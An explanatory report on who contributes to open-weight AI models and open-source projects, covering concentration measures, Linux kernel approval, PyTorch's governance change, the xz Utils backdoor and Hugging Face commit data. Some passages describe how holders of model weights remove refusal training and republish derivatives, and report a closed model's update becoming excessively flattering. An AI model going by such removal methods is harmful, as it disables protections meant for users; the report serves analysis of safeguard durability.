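# Who contributes to open-weight AI models, and who can change their safeguards

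## Open weights, safeguards and how concentration is measured

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. Companies trained all four, but once a model is released, others retrain it for a language or a profession, compress it for cheaper hardware, convert it to other file formats and upload the results. Some add or repair safeguards, which are any measures intended to stop a model from giving harmful or forbidden output, and others remove them. Open-source software has a similar division of labour among people who write code, approve it or only use it, and researchers have long counted who does what. Similar counts now exist for models, and their results depend heavily on what is counted.

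### What a release contains

A model's weights are numbers that a computer adjusts step by step during training until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. They hold nearly everything the model has learned. Kimi K2, a large Chinese open-weight model, has a trillion of them. A release normally consists of the files that hold the weights, some code for running the model, a licence and a descriptive page called the model card. The company usually keeps the training data and training code. For that reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls most public models "open-weight" rather than "open source". Llama, for instance, comes with code for running the model but not for training it, and its licence restricts what users may do.

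The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, expects the developer of an open-source AI model to give "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data as well. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The share of downloads that went to models with available training data fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to about 39 per cent in 2025.

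Weights also differ from source code in how people can work on them together. Source code is text, so a contributor can change a few lines, a maintainer (a person with the right to accept changes into a project's official version) can read them, and anyone can see afterwards what changed. A weight file has no comparable text to read, and no line in it contains the instruction to refuse a request. Further training can shift a vast number of values slightly, and the practical way to learn the effect is to test the altered model. People therefore seldom contribute improvements to the original as small changes that someone can review. They publish derivative models instead, each with its own files and page.

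A closed model's weights stay on the company's computers, and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface (API). The company can monitor requests, block a user, add a filter overnight or withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this case with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights and which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI cannot recall that model, because hosting sites can delete their own copies but not those people have already saved.

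Some companies let customers train a hosted model further without giving them the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that this further training can also override safeguards. The company can still close the customer's account.

### Where the safeguards sit

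A developer can filter the training data, leaving out hazardous virology papers, for example, so that the model never learns their content. Of the methods now available, this one seems to hold up best after a model is released. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it can resist harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later. But Casper and colleagues judge that filtering works for whole fields of science and engineering, not for niche topics or general tendencies such as toxicity, and they cite one attempt on gpt-oss that had no useful effect. Filtering also doesn't limit what a model can do with a document that a user supplies.

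Once a model's weights are public, nobody can filter its training data again. The original developer can train a new model at full cost, and outsiders can try to train the released one on what was filtered out. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and training, so a "durable" safeguard is one that takes a lot of both to undo.

Refusal training comes after the main training run. The developer trains the model on examples and human ratings until it declines certain requests, and the resulting behaviour is stored in the weights with everything else. Several experiments in the literature review of *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) show that people who hold the weights can remove this behaviour cheaply. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that further training on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's refusals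 by accident, so a derivative that refuses less than its parent was not necessarily made to do so. The term "uncensored model" properly covers only derivatives whose makers removed the refusal training on purpose, and a count of those leaves out the accidental cases. People who hold the weights can also repair a model by training refusals into it.

A safety classifier is a separate model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks what it rates as harmful. Some developers publish one with their weights. It protects only while the system's operator chooses to run it, and a person with the weights on a private machine can leave it off. Tse and colleagues still recommend classifiers because they prevent accidental misuse and give other developers a starting point for their own safety systems.

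The remaining safeguards are rules. A host (a site that stores model files for download) can set terms of service and take down models that break them. A deployer (an organisation that runs a model for its users) can set conditions of use, watch for abuse and close accounts. Both can change their own rules at any time, but neither can access copies on other people's computers. Tse and colleagues nonetheless consider platforms and deployers the main means of control left after release. They add that restrictions on using an original model do not reliably carry over when someone uploads a derivative. Licences and laws impose duties on the people involved, but give no one technical control over the files.

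### Three powers over a model

The question of who can change a model's safeguards has at least three answers, depending on which copy one has in mind.

Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can change their own copy. That could be a very large group for small models, but it is much smaller for the biggest ones because, as Tse and colleagues note, running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and expertise.

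The original developer controls the page where an open-weight model was first released, and so decides what changes in the official version. Outsiders can suggest corrections there, as they can in a software project. But a corrected release reaches only the people who choose to download it, while a company that hosts its model can give every user the fix at once.

It is harder to tell who can change what most people download. Often it is the original developer. But many users take a compressed or converted copy from somebody else, and Longpre and colleagues describe a layer of intermediaries who prepare such copies. Intermediaries who publish the most popular copy of a model decide, in practice, which trained-in safeguards reach its users, whether or not they mean to. A host that removes a file from its site also has some of this power.

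Even if equally few people could remove a model's safeguards as could repair them, their work would not have equal effect. A person who wants a model without refusals needs only one altered copy, and someone else can make it. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it, after which people with no special skill download the result. A person who repairs a model protects others only if they adopt the repaired version, and people who intend to misuse a model have the least reason to adopt it.

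### Three measures of concentration

Studies of how work is divided among contributors usually rely on three measures, all calculated from each contributor's share of the work. If a contributor made 20 of 100 changes, their share *s* is 0.20. The shares of all *n* contributors add up to 1.

The top-k share is the sum of the *k* largest shares, with *s₁* as the largest:

top-k share = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

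It is easy to read, but it ignores everyone below the cut and does not reveal how the leaders divide the total among themselves.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of all the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large contributors extra weight. The index runs from near 0, with many small contributors, to 1, with a single one. If *n* contributors have equal shares, the index is 1/*n*, so the reciprocal, 1/HHI, is the number of equal contributors that would produce the same value. Competition authorities compute the index from percentages, so their scale runs to 10,000. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that United States agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, or 0.18 on the scale from 0 to 1. The agencies set that threshold for markets with sellers and buyers, so it does not apply to edits or downloads. Akimitsu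 also cites a warning from the economics literature that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power. The same caution applies to software and models, where someone who makes few changes may hold the sole right to approve changes.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality across everyone in the count. Put the contributors in order from smallest to largest and let *Cᵢ* be the combined share of the *i* smallest. Then

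G = [n + 1 − 2 × (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ)] / n

A value of 0 means equal shares. The maximum in a group of *n* is (*n* − 1)/*n*, which approaches 1 as the group grows but is only 0.8 in a group of five.

Take an invented project in which five people did 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the work.

| Contributor | Share | Share squared | Running total from the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
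| D | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 1.00 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.3250 | 2.00 |

The top-1 share is 50 per cent and the top-3 share is 85 per cent. The HHI is 0.325, equivalent to about 3.1 equal contributors. The Gini coefficient is (5 + 1 − 2 × 2.00) / 5 = 0.40.

If 95 more people registered for the project and did nothing, the top-3 share and the HHI would not change, but the Gini coefficient would rise from 0.40 to 0.97, because *n* would now be 100. Something similar happens in real data with many minor participants. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers business ties among 3,677 companies, collected from news articles, press releases and company blogs. The Gini coefficient is 0.835 and the top 10 per cent of companies hold 80 per cent of the ties, yet the HHI is only 0.020, equivalent to 51 equal companies. Most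 firms have few ties, and no single firm has close to a majority. The "top 10 per cent" in that study is nearly 370 companies, which a hasty reader could mistake for a top ten.

### What to count

All these figures depend on the unit counted. If A and B in the invented project work for the same company, a count by employer gives shares of 70, 15, 10 and 5 per cent, and the HHI rises from 0.325 to 0.525. Merging contributors can only raise the index, so a count by country never gives a lower value than a count by company of the same activity. Splitting a contributor lowers the index, so if A is one person who divides the work evenly between two accounts, a count by account gives 0.200 instead of 0.325.

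Contributors who declare no employer are the hardest to handle when measuring concentration. Suppose A is a label for fifty unrelated accounts, each with 1 per cent of the work. Counting them separately lowers the HHI to 0.080, while grouping them makes them look like one dominant contributor. The choice matters in practice because Longpre and colleagues give unaffiliated users their own row in a ranking of countries, alongside the United States and China. Someone with no listed affiliation may also be an employee who left the field blank rather than a volunteer. Company boundaries can be unclear too. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* counts DeepMind, Google and Alphabet as one organisation rather than three.

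The choice of which activity to count matters as much. A commit is one recorded change to the files in a repository, the online folder that holds a project or a model. One commit may correct a spelling mistake in a model card and another may add weights that took months to train, but each counts as one commit. Uploads measure how much is published, which is a poor guide to how much is used. Hugging Face held about 2.56 million model repositories at the time of the 2026 snapshot in *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026). Only a small fraction of those models had links to public applications on the site, and the most-linked tenth of that fraction accounted for 79.8 per cent of the links.

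Downloads measure adoption better than uploads do, but the data need cleaning. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6 per cent of all downloads. A count of uploads would give each of the dropped models, more than half of the total, the same weight as Llama. Automated downloads also distort the figures. For example, one widely used program for running models downloads OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, during its routine tests. To limit such effects, Longpre and colleagues often count only downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

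A download of a compressed version of Llama can be credited to Meta or to the account that compressed it. Longpre and colleagues accept both methods and use each for different purposes. Crediting Meta makes sense in a study of how far the original developers' influence extends, but in a study of safeguards it would hide who last altered the model. Identifying the model from which a derivative was made can also be difficult. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, relies on a Hugging Face tag that names this parent model. Longpre and colleagues found that the site's records often lacked such information, and paid annotators to supply it for 2,875 of the most downloaded models. For the hundreds of thousands of others, identifying the parent depends largely on what the uploader chose to declare.

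## Linux, PyTorch and xz Utils: who writes and who approves open-source code

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone, keep unusually full records of their work. Each change is recorded with the name of the person who wrote it and, in most cases, a maintainer who accepted it, so anyone can count authors and approvers separately. Thousands of people write changes, but a few dozen approve most of them. PyTorch, a software framework for building and training AI models, changed hands in 2022, and economists have measured who contributed more afterwards and who contributed less. xz Utils, a compression package found on almost every Linux system, had a single approver until an attacker became the second.

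### How a change gets into the kernel

A developer who wants to change the kernel writes a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove, and posts it to the mailing list for the relevant subsystem, such as networking, sound or graphics. *How the development process works*, a guide in the kernel's documentation, describes the next steps. Other developers on the list reply with comments, and the author usually revises the patch and posts it again. When the patch is nearly ready, the subsystem's maintainer adds it to a separate copy of the source code called the subsystem tree. The patch then goes into linux-next, which combines all the subsystem trees so that developers can find conflicts between them. A maintainer's acceptance does not guarantee that the patch will reach the official version of the kernel, called the mainline.

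Linus Torvalds, who began Linux in 1991, controls the mainline. Every nine or ten weeks he opens a "merge window" of about two weeks, in which he pulls in the subsystem trees. He then publishes a series of test versions, accepting little except fixes, until he considers the kernel ready. In *Linux 7.1-rc1*, Torvalds reported about 13,000 changes in one such window, along with a thousand merges, which join separate lines of development. No one can read 13,000 changes closely in two weeks, so he has to trust the maintainers who send them.

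When Linux 7.1 came out in June 2026, 11,633 changes were waiting in linux-next for the following release, according to *-next status as at v7.1* (Brown, 2026). Three trees (graphics, networking and Arm-based chips) held 37 per cent of them. Brown also named two trees where a committer's sign-off was missing.

A sign-off is a line at the end of a patch that reads "Signed-off-by" followed by a name. Authors add one to certify that they have the right to submit the code, and the maintainer who applies the patch to a tree adds another. Sign-offs by people other than the author are therefore a reasonable measure of who lets changes in. Anyone who has examined a patch can offer a "Reviewed-by" line, which may persuade the maintainer but does not put the patch into a tree.

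### Counting authors and approvers

The news site LWN publishes statistics on most Linux kernel releases. For version 6.19, released on 8 February 2026, *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) reports 14,344 changesets (commits other than merges) from 2,141 developers and 227 known employers. Intel's staff wrote the most, 11.1 per cent. Developers known to have no employer behind their work wrote 3.9 per cent, and those whose affiliation LWN could not establish wrote 9.8 per cent. If everyone with a listed employer was doing that employer's work, volunteers wrote between about 4 and 14 per cent of the changes.

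The ranking of approvers is different, as Corbet's figures for selected employers show.

| Employer | Changes written (%) | Sign-offs on others' changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 11.1 | 9.5 |
| Google | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| Red Hat | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Renesas Electronics | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| AMD | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Meta | 2.6 | 11.8 |
| Linaro | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Arm | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| Unknown | 9.8 | 3.1 |
| None | 3.9 | 1.6 |

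Meta's staff wrote 379 changes and signed off 1,544 by other people. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer who works at Meta, gave 991 of those sign-offs, and without them Meta's share would be about 4 per cent. Mark Brown gave an even larger proportion of Arm's sign-offs, 946 of 1,171. A company can gain or lose a good deal of influence over the kernel when one maintainer changes jobs.

Approving code is more concentrated among employers than writing it, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared shares. For the named employers in LWN's full tables, the HHI is 0.033 for writing and 0.058 for approving, the same as if the work were split equally among about 30 and 17 employers, respectively. The tables list only the twenty largest entries, but the remaining employers would add less than 0.003 to either figure.

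Some of the gap is due to missing information. LWN does not know who employs the people who wrote nearly a tenth of the changes, and the calculation treats their shares as too small to matter. Leaving out everybody without a named employer and rescaling the remaining shares to 100 per cent gives an index of 0.048 for writing and 0.064 for approving. Approval is then about a third more concentrated than writing, compared with three-quarters in the first calculation. On either method, no company comes close to controlling the kernel.

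The difference is much larger between individuals. The twenty most active authors wrote 18 per cent of the changes in Linux 6.19, while the twenty most active approvers gave 47 per cent of the sign-offs. LWN does not publish everyone's share, but its figures show that the index is below 0.007 for authors, which corresponds to at least 140 authors with equal shares, and at least 0.018 for approvers, which corresponds to at most about 55 approvers with equal shares.

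Sign-offs understate the concentration of approval in one respect, because they record the maintainer who first applied a patch, not those who later pulled in the whole tree. Torvalds is therefore not among the top twenty, although every change passes through him. On the other hand, sign-offs leave out reviewers. In 6.19, 56 per cent of changes carried a Reviewed-by line, and Charles Keepax reviewed 310 patches in the 70-day cycle, mostly for sound drivers.

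Corbet's percentages imply about 13,100 sign-offs by people other than the change's author, for 14,344 changes. At least 1,200 changes, about one in twelve, therefore went in with only the author's sign-off. Maintainers can apply their own patches to their own trees, and the next person to decide whether to accept them is whoever pulls the tree.

Employers' shares of authorship change little from one release to the next. The same calculation gives an HHI of 0.035 for version 6.17, using figures from *Development statistics for 6.17* (Corbet, 2025), and 0.034 for version 7.0, using figures from *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (Corbet, 2026). Counts of changed lines vary far more. In 6.17, Dennis Dalessandro contributed two commits, one of which deleted an old network driver. That deletion was enough to put his employer, Cornelis Networks, second among companies by lines changed.

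### More authors for the same approvers

Corbet followed 5,424 developers who made their first contribution between early 2019 and mid-2022. Of these, 36 per cent contributed to only one release, while just under 20 per cent were still contributing in 2025. Maintainers have to deal with the bugs in the code that one-time contributors leave behind.

The number of developers contributing to each Linux release has grown quickly during 2026. Version 7.0, in April, had 2,362, of whom 489 were new to the kernel. Version 7.2, in August, had 2,652, according to BayLibre (2026), a contractor that works on the kernel. *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports 18,765 commits from 3,021 developers, 807 of them new, for version 7.3, released on 18 October. That is 41 per cent more developers than eight months earlier. People of unknown affiliation had already made 11.7 per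 cent of the changes in 7.0, compared with Intel's 10.8 per cent, and Corbet links the rise in their share to the influx of newcomers.

The next release, Linux 7.4, will probably be larger again. *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a count of 19,671 commits since 7.3, before testing had begun. AI may not be the whole explanation. *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) says many people expect 7.4 to be the next version with long-term support, which gives companies a reason to get their work into this release.

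Still, AI tools account for some of the growth. In August Torvalds attributed the unusual number of late fixes to reviews by such tools, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. Developers are supposed to mark AI-assisted changes with an "Assisted-by" line. Only 31 commits in Linux 7.0 had one, about 0.2 per cent, but the share was roughly 5 per cent by 7.2, according to LWN figures reported by OMG! Ubuntu (2026). Corbet noted in April that many contributors leave the line out, so neither number is a good estimate of actual use.

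A tool that helps people write patches makes more work for the people who approve them. Vaughan-Nichols reports that the maintainers of Kicinski's networking subsystem merged 632 patches as fixes and 648 as new development for Linux 7.3. Kicinski estimated that between a third and a half of the second group were low-priority fixes and tidying that seemed to come from AI, and described the maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". They use several AI models to help with review, but Kicinski said the models' help is limited.

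Linux networking maintainers have long tried to get more patch authors to review other people's work. Kicinski (2026), in *netdev development stats for 7.1*, gives participants a score that is roughly the number of patches they reviewed minus the number they posted. A company whose staff post many patches and review few gets a low score. This gives authors a reason to review, but reviewing remains voluntary, and the same few maintainers still make the final decision on each patch.

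### Who carries fixes into older kernels

Most people's phones, servers and routers run an older version of the kernel, often with changes by the manufacturer, and a security fix in the mainline kernel doesn't protect them until somebody copies it to the older version. This matters because bugs can stay hidden for a long time. Corbet found that two of the bugs developers fixed in version 6.17 had been in the code since at least 2005.

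Greg Kroah-Hartman and Sasha Levin copy most of the fixes from the mainline Linux kernel into the stable kernels. They are the listed maintainers of all six kernels that currently have long-term support, from 5.10 to 6.18. They seldom write the fixes. With rare exceptions, a fix must be in the mainline first, so a subsystem maintainer has already accepted it. That maintainer or the fix's author can mark it for the stable kernels, and Kroah-Hartman and Levin also select fixes that nobody marked. They then post the batch for review, normally for about two days, so that developers can object and companies can test it on their own hardware. If a fix does not fit the older code, they may ask its author for a version that does.

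A batch of fixes can go out every week or so. Distributors such as Debian build packages from these kernels and deliver them through automatic updates. Some companies maintain their own older kernels and choose the fixes themselves, and phone makers may take much longer to pass an update on. Kroah-Hartman and Levin decide which fixes are available to all these organisations, but not when a particular phone receives them.

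The stable maintainers also decide how long support lasts. In February 2026 Kroah-Hartman extended it for several kernels, including version 6.12, which will now receive fixes until December 2028, two years longer than planned. According to It's FOSS's *Your Linux LTS Kernel Will Be Supported Longer Than You Thought*, he cited discussions with companies and with the other stable maintainer. Companies can therefore influence the decision, and some contribute testing, but a kernel gets long-term support only if a maintainer has the time and the need to look after it.

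Linux 5.4 shows what happens when maintainers stop updating a version. Its last update came out on 3 December 2025, and Kroah-Hartman announced that it had 1,539 documented flaws without a fix, as LWN reported. These were entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The kernel's developers register almost any bug that might affect security, so many of the 1,539 would be of no use to an attacker, but the number can only grow. Anyone may keep repairing 5.4, since the source is public, and a company that depends on it may well do so for its own products. Other users would then need to find that company's version and have a reason to trust it.

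### PyTorch after Meta gave up control

Companies that compete with one another also work together on PyTorch, which *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Daneshyan and colleagues, 2024) calls "co-opetition". Facebook, now Meta, launched PyTorch in 2016 and ran it until September 2022, when it transferred the project to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. Companies such as Google Cloud and Microsoft took seats on its governing board. By the time of the transfer, more than 18,000 organisations had used PyTorch, according to ITPro's *Meta passes PyTorch ownership to Linux Foundation*.

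The transfer is useful to researchers because it changed who controlled PyTorch without changing who could use it, and outside developers had no warning. PyTorch was open source before and after, so anyone could use, copy and alter it. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, distinguish these "access rights" from "control rights", the power to decide what happens to a shared technology in future circumstances that no contract can settle beforehand. In most earlier studies the two had changed together, so it was hard to tell which of them affected outsiders' willingness to contribute.

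Yue and Nagle collected the contributions that 4,138 people made to PyTorch between April 2020 and September 2023. About a third of these people worked for Meta, and they made more than 70 per cent of the commits, so PyTorch looks much less dependent on Meta when measured by contributors than by commits. Another 964 people worked for 72 of the most important outside firms, including Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and made 7.19 per cent of the commits. People from smaller organisations or with no identifiable employer made the rest.

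Yue and Nagle estimated the effect of the transfer using difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much one group's activity changed after an event with how much another group's changed over the same months. If the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, the difference between those changes is the effect of the event. For some comparisons, they used PyTorch's many occasional contributors as the second group.

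Participation by outside firms rose by about 25 per cent and stayed at the higher level. Meta's participation rose at first and then dropped sharply, so the total number of contributors grew only a little. Nearly all of the gain among outside firms came from chip makers. Application developers and cloud providers, which use PyTorch in their own products, contributed about as much as before.

Yue and Nagle attribute this to what economists call hold-up. A chip maker has to write and maintain a lot of code to make PyTorch run well on its chips, and that code is worth little elsewhere. While Meta was in charge, it could in principle have made a later decision that wasted the investment, or asked for something in return for not doing so. A foundation with several companies on its board is less likely to do either. A firm that only uses PyTorch has less to lose, because it can keep its current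 version or move to another framework.

The transfer's effect is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later, which gave every chip maker new reasons to invest in AI software, whoever governed PyTorch. Yue and Nagle partly allow for this by comparing PyTorch with TensorFlow, a similar framework that Google controls, and the result for chip makers holds. But researchers were already leaving TensorFlow for PyTorch, so a chip maker with more money to spend might have spent it on PyTorch anyway. Nagle's research group also receives funding from the Linux Foundation, as the paper discloses, though the foundation had no part in the analysis.

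Meta remained a major contributor after the change in control. If the outside firms' commits grew in step with their participation, a 25 per cent rise would take them from about 7 per cent of the total to about 9. Seats on the board did not give companies the right to approve code. The PyTorch project reserves technical decisions for maintainers, whom it appoints as individuals, and many of the most senior maintainers worked for Meta at the time of the transfer. The board could reassure outsiders about the project's future even though most of the people who reviewed their patches stayed the same.

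### The backdoor in xz Utils

xz Utils compresses files, and many other programs rely on its code library to do the same. For most of its history one person in Finland, Lasse Collin, maintained it without pay. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch, and useful ones followed. The next spring, other accounts began to complain on the mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over to somebody else. No one has traced real people behind these accounts, and investigators generally believe that they were part of the plot. Collin answered in June 2022 that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded the list that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". He added that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

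Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reports that Jia Tan could put changes straight into the official repository by the end of 2022 and first published a release in March 2023. Neither of the project's two approvers needed the other's agreement, so adding the second, an obvious remedy for relying on a lone maintainer, also added a second person who could let in malicious code alone.

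In February 2024, Jia Tan used that power to release version 5.6.0, which contained a backdoor. It would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Several Linux distributions had modified SSH in a way that made it load the xz library, which it does not otherwise use. Jia Tan hid most of the malicious code inside compressed test files, which a reviewer cannot read as text. The instruction that activated the code was in the packaged release that distributors download but not in the public repository, where other developers would have looked.

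Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the xz backdoor by accident. While measuring the speed of a test system in March 2024, he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz, a project in which he had no role. The program's behaviour alerted him to the problem, and he could find its source because the code was open.

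Freund reported the backdoor to Debian and a private list of distributors' security teams on 28 March, and Debian replaced the package with an older version the same day. He went public on 29 March, and other distributors withdrew the release within hours, five weeks after its publication. The affected versions had reached Debian's testing branches, pre-release versions of Fedora and a few distributions that always ship the latest software. They had not reached the stable editions of Debian or Red Hat, which most servers run, because these distributors wait months or years before adopting a new version.

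Most affected users could fix the problem with an ordinary update, without knowing what xz was. Replacing the package was much easier than finding out what else Jia Tan might have done. Joey Hess, a former Debian developer, counted at least 750 commits or other contributions by Jia Tan and pointed out that many of them were in the older version Debian had gone back to. Collin reviewed the code and published a cleaned release, 5.6.2, at the end of May.

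In August 2025, more than a year after every major distributor had removed the backdoor, the security company Binarly reported that at least 35 images on Docker Hub still contained it. Developers use this site to share ready-made system images, which do not update themselves after someone downloads them. The affected images remained available because distributors' updates could not change them. They posed little danger, since an attacker would need the secret key and a running SSH service.

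### Packages with one or two developers

Many widely used packages depend on as few people as xz did. *Census III of Free and Open Source Software* (2024), a study by the Linux Foundation and Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science, used scans of software at more than 10,000 companies to identify the open-source packages that appear most often in commercial products. Nagle, who also co-wrote the PyTorch study, led the work. In 17 per cent of the 50 most used projects outside npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, a single developer made more than 80 per cent of the year's commits, and in 40 per cent one or two developers did. By comparison, the two most active authors in the 6.19 Linux kernel together wrote 5 per cent of commits.

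The census counts authors, but in a project this small the main author usually approves changes too. A project with few authors is not necessarily neglected. Some compression and date-handling libraries are more or less finished, and one person can maintain them in a few hours a month. Problems arise when that person falls ill, loses interest or a stranger offers to help, and no one else can judge the offer.

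The kernel also has few approvers relative to its authors, but what Jia Tan did would be harder to do there. A subsystem maintainer has to accept an unknown developer's patch, and then Torvalds has to merge it. A stable maintainer or a distributor also has to pick it up before it reaches most users. None of these people reads everything, and a trusted maintainer with bad intentions might get something past them. But each of them can refuse a patch, and the sign-offs record who accepted it. In xz, once Jia Tan had the right to publish releases, only the distributors could still refuse one, and several of them accepted the release.

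Concentration measures such as the HHI give the same result whether two approvers must both agree or can each act alone. Requiring both to agree gives better protection against a malicious change, but letting either act alone makes urgent repairs faster. For xz after 2022, adding an approver lowered the measured concentration and made the attack possible.

Anyone who disagrees with Torvalds or Collin can copy the source and publish a different version, as companies routinely do with the kernel. The approvers have power because distributors fetch the official version and most users take whatever the distributor sends. This lets a handful of people repair millions of machines in a few days, and most of the machines' owners never hear that anything was wrong.

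## Model repositories on Hugging Face: who commits changes

Hugging Face stores each model in a repository that uses Git, the version-control program written for the Linux kernel. Git keeps a dated list of commits and their authors, so researchers can count contributors to models much as they do for Linux. Only a repository's owner, or members of the organisation that owns it, can commit directly. Anyone else can start a discussion or open a pull request, a proposed change that the owner may accept. Most repositories have one committer and a few commits, and people who want a different model start a new repository.

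### The count in October 2023

For *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024), Osborne, Ding and Kirk retrieved the commit history of all 348,181 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2023. They removed bots and then looked for people who appeared under more than one name, which can happen because Git takes the name from settings on the contributor's own computer. A program flagged similar usernames among people who had committed to the same repository. It also compared 1,979 usernames that looked like real names with all the others. The researchers checked these matches by hand and looked up the 700 developers with the most connections. They merged 546 of 101,144 names, about half a per cent.

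Most of the model repositories (87 per cent) had one contributor. The average number of committers was 1.06, so at most about a tenth of the repositories could have had two or more. BLOOM, a multilingual language model, had the most committers, with 18.

Commits to a model repository record who uploaded or edited files, and a company can publish a large team's work through one employee's account. BLOOM's commit history leaves out nearly all of the more than 1,000 volunteers who took part in the project. The 87 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many models one person made, but a better guide to how few people change the published files.

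Osborne and colleagues also mapped who worked with whom. They recorded a link from one developer to another if both had committed to the same repository, and gave it more weight the more commits the first had made. They found that 89 per cent of developers had no links. The other 10,524 had a median of two links, which typically means one partner, since two people who share a repository are normally linked in both directions. Even that may overstate cooperation, because the two could have edited different files a year apart without ever exchanging a message.

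Commits were also unevenly spread across the repositories. About 30 per cent of models accounted for 80 per cent of commits, and the median model had three commits. More people took part in discussions than made commits, at least on a few popular models. As many as 240 people started discussions on a single model, compared with BLOOM's 18 committers, but 84 per cent of models had no discussions.

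### Models in demonstration apps

Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, which are web apps where people can try models. Osborne and colleagues ranked models by how many Spaces used them. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranked first, with 1,747 Spaces, and at least half of the models were used in only one.

Meta had built 8 of the 100 most used models, Google 7, Stability AI 5, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Fudan University 4 each. These six counts total 32, but the paper credits "five organisations" with 33 per cent. A Stability AI employee had published another 5 models under a personal account. Including those gives Stability AI 10, more than Meta. Stability AI, Meta, Google and any two of the organisations with 4 then total 33, which may explain the paper's figure. In a tally by account type, the employee's 5 models would look like the work of an unaffiliated individual.

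A second ranking, by how often apps used models together, has different leaders. The non-profit research group EleutherAI had 15 of the top 100 models and Meta had 12, while Google and OpenAI were not among the top five organizations. An app that offers a long list of chatbots counts as using every pair of them together, so a few such apps can push a model far up this ranking.

### What a commit usually changes

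*How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) counted the files that people edited in more than 2.5 million commits to about 380,000 models, using data from November 2023.

| File | Contents | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| .gitattributes | Settings for storing large files | 381,570 |
| README.md | The model card | 224,789 |
| config.json | The model's architecture and settings | 184,631 |
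| pytorch_model.bin | Weights, in a common format | 137,669 |
| tokenizer_config.json | Settings for splitting text into units | 137,196 |

There are about as many edits to `.gitattributes` files as there are models, because Hugging Face normally adds this file when someone creates a repository. A typical model with three commits may therefore have one to set up storage, one to upload the weights and one to describe them. Edits to the model card and settings outnumber edits to one type of weight file three to one. The effects of refusal training are stored in the weights, so most commits cannot change them.

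Very long commit histories can also be misleading, because some people set their training program to upload the weights after every step, which may produce thousands of commits from one person in a single project. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023), an earlier paper from the same research group, reports a median of 27 minutes between commits and a mean of 52.6 days. Most commits therefore come within the same working session as the previous one, and a minority come months or years later.

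The same paper sorts models into two groups by how actively people maintain them. The active group, 16.4 per cent of models, averaged 29 commits per model, compared with 3 in the other group. But it averaged only 1.5 authors per model, compared with 1.1, so even a well-maintained model usually depends on one or two people. The paper gives BLOOM 22 authors rather than 18, a difference that duplicate names could explain. Merging half a per cent of names hardly affects a site-wide average, but it can change the author count for the few repositories with many contributors.

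To find out why people made changes, the group ran 2.76 million commit messages through a classifier, which labelled 89.3 per cent as improvements or routine updates and 2.5 per cent as corrections. The first category is too broad to be much use here because it includes both "update README.md" and "update pytorch_model.bin", and only the second can alter what a model does. Many messages are also uninformative. *From OSS to Open Source AI* (Ye and Zhou, 2026) found that only 5.5 per cent of 212,085 commits to popular models had a message that was neither blank nor trivial. The proportion on GitHub, the main site for open-source code, was even lower.

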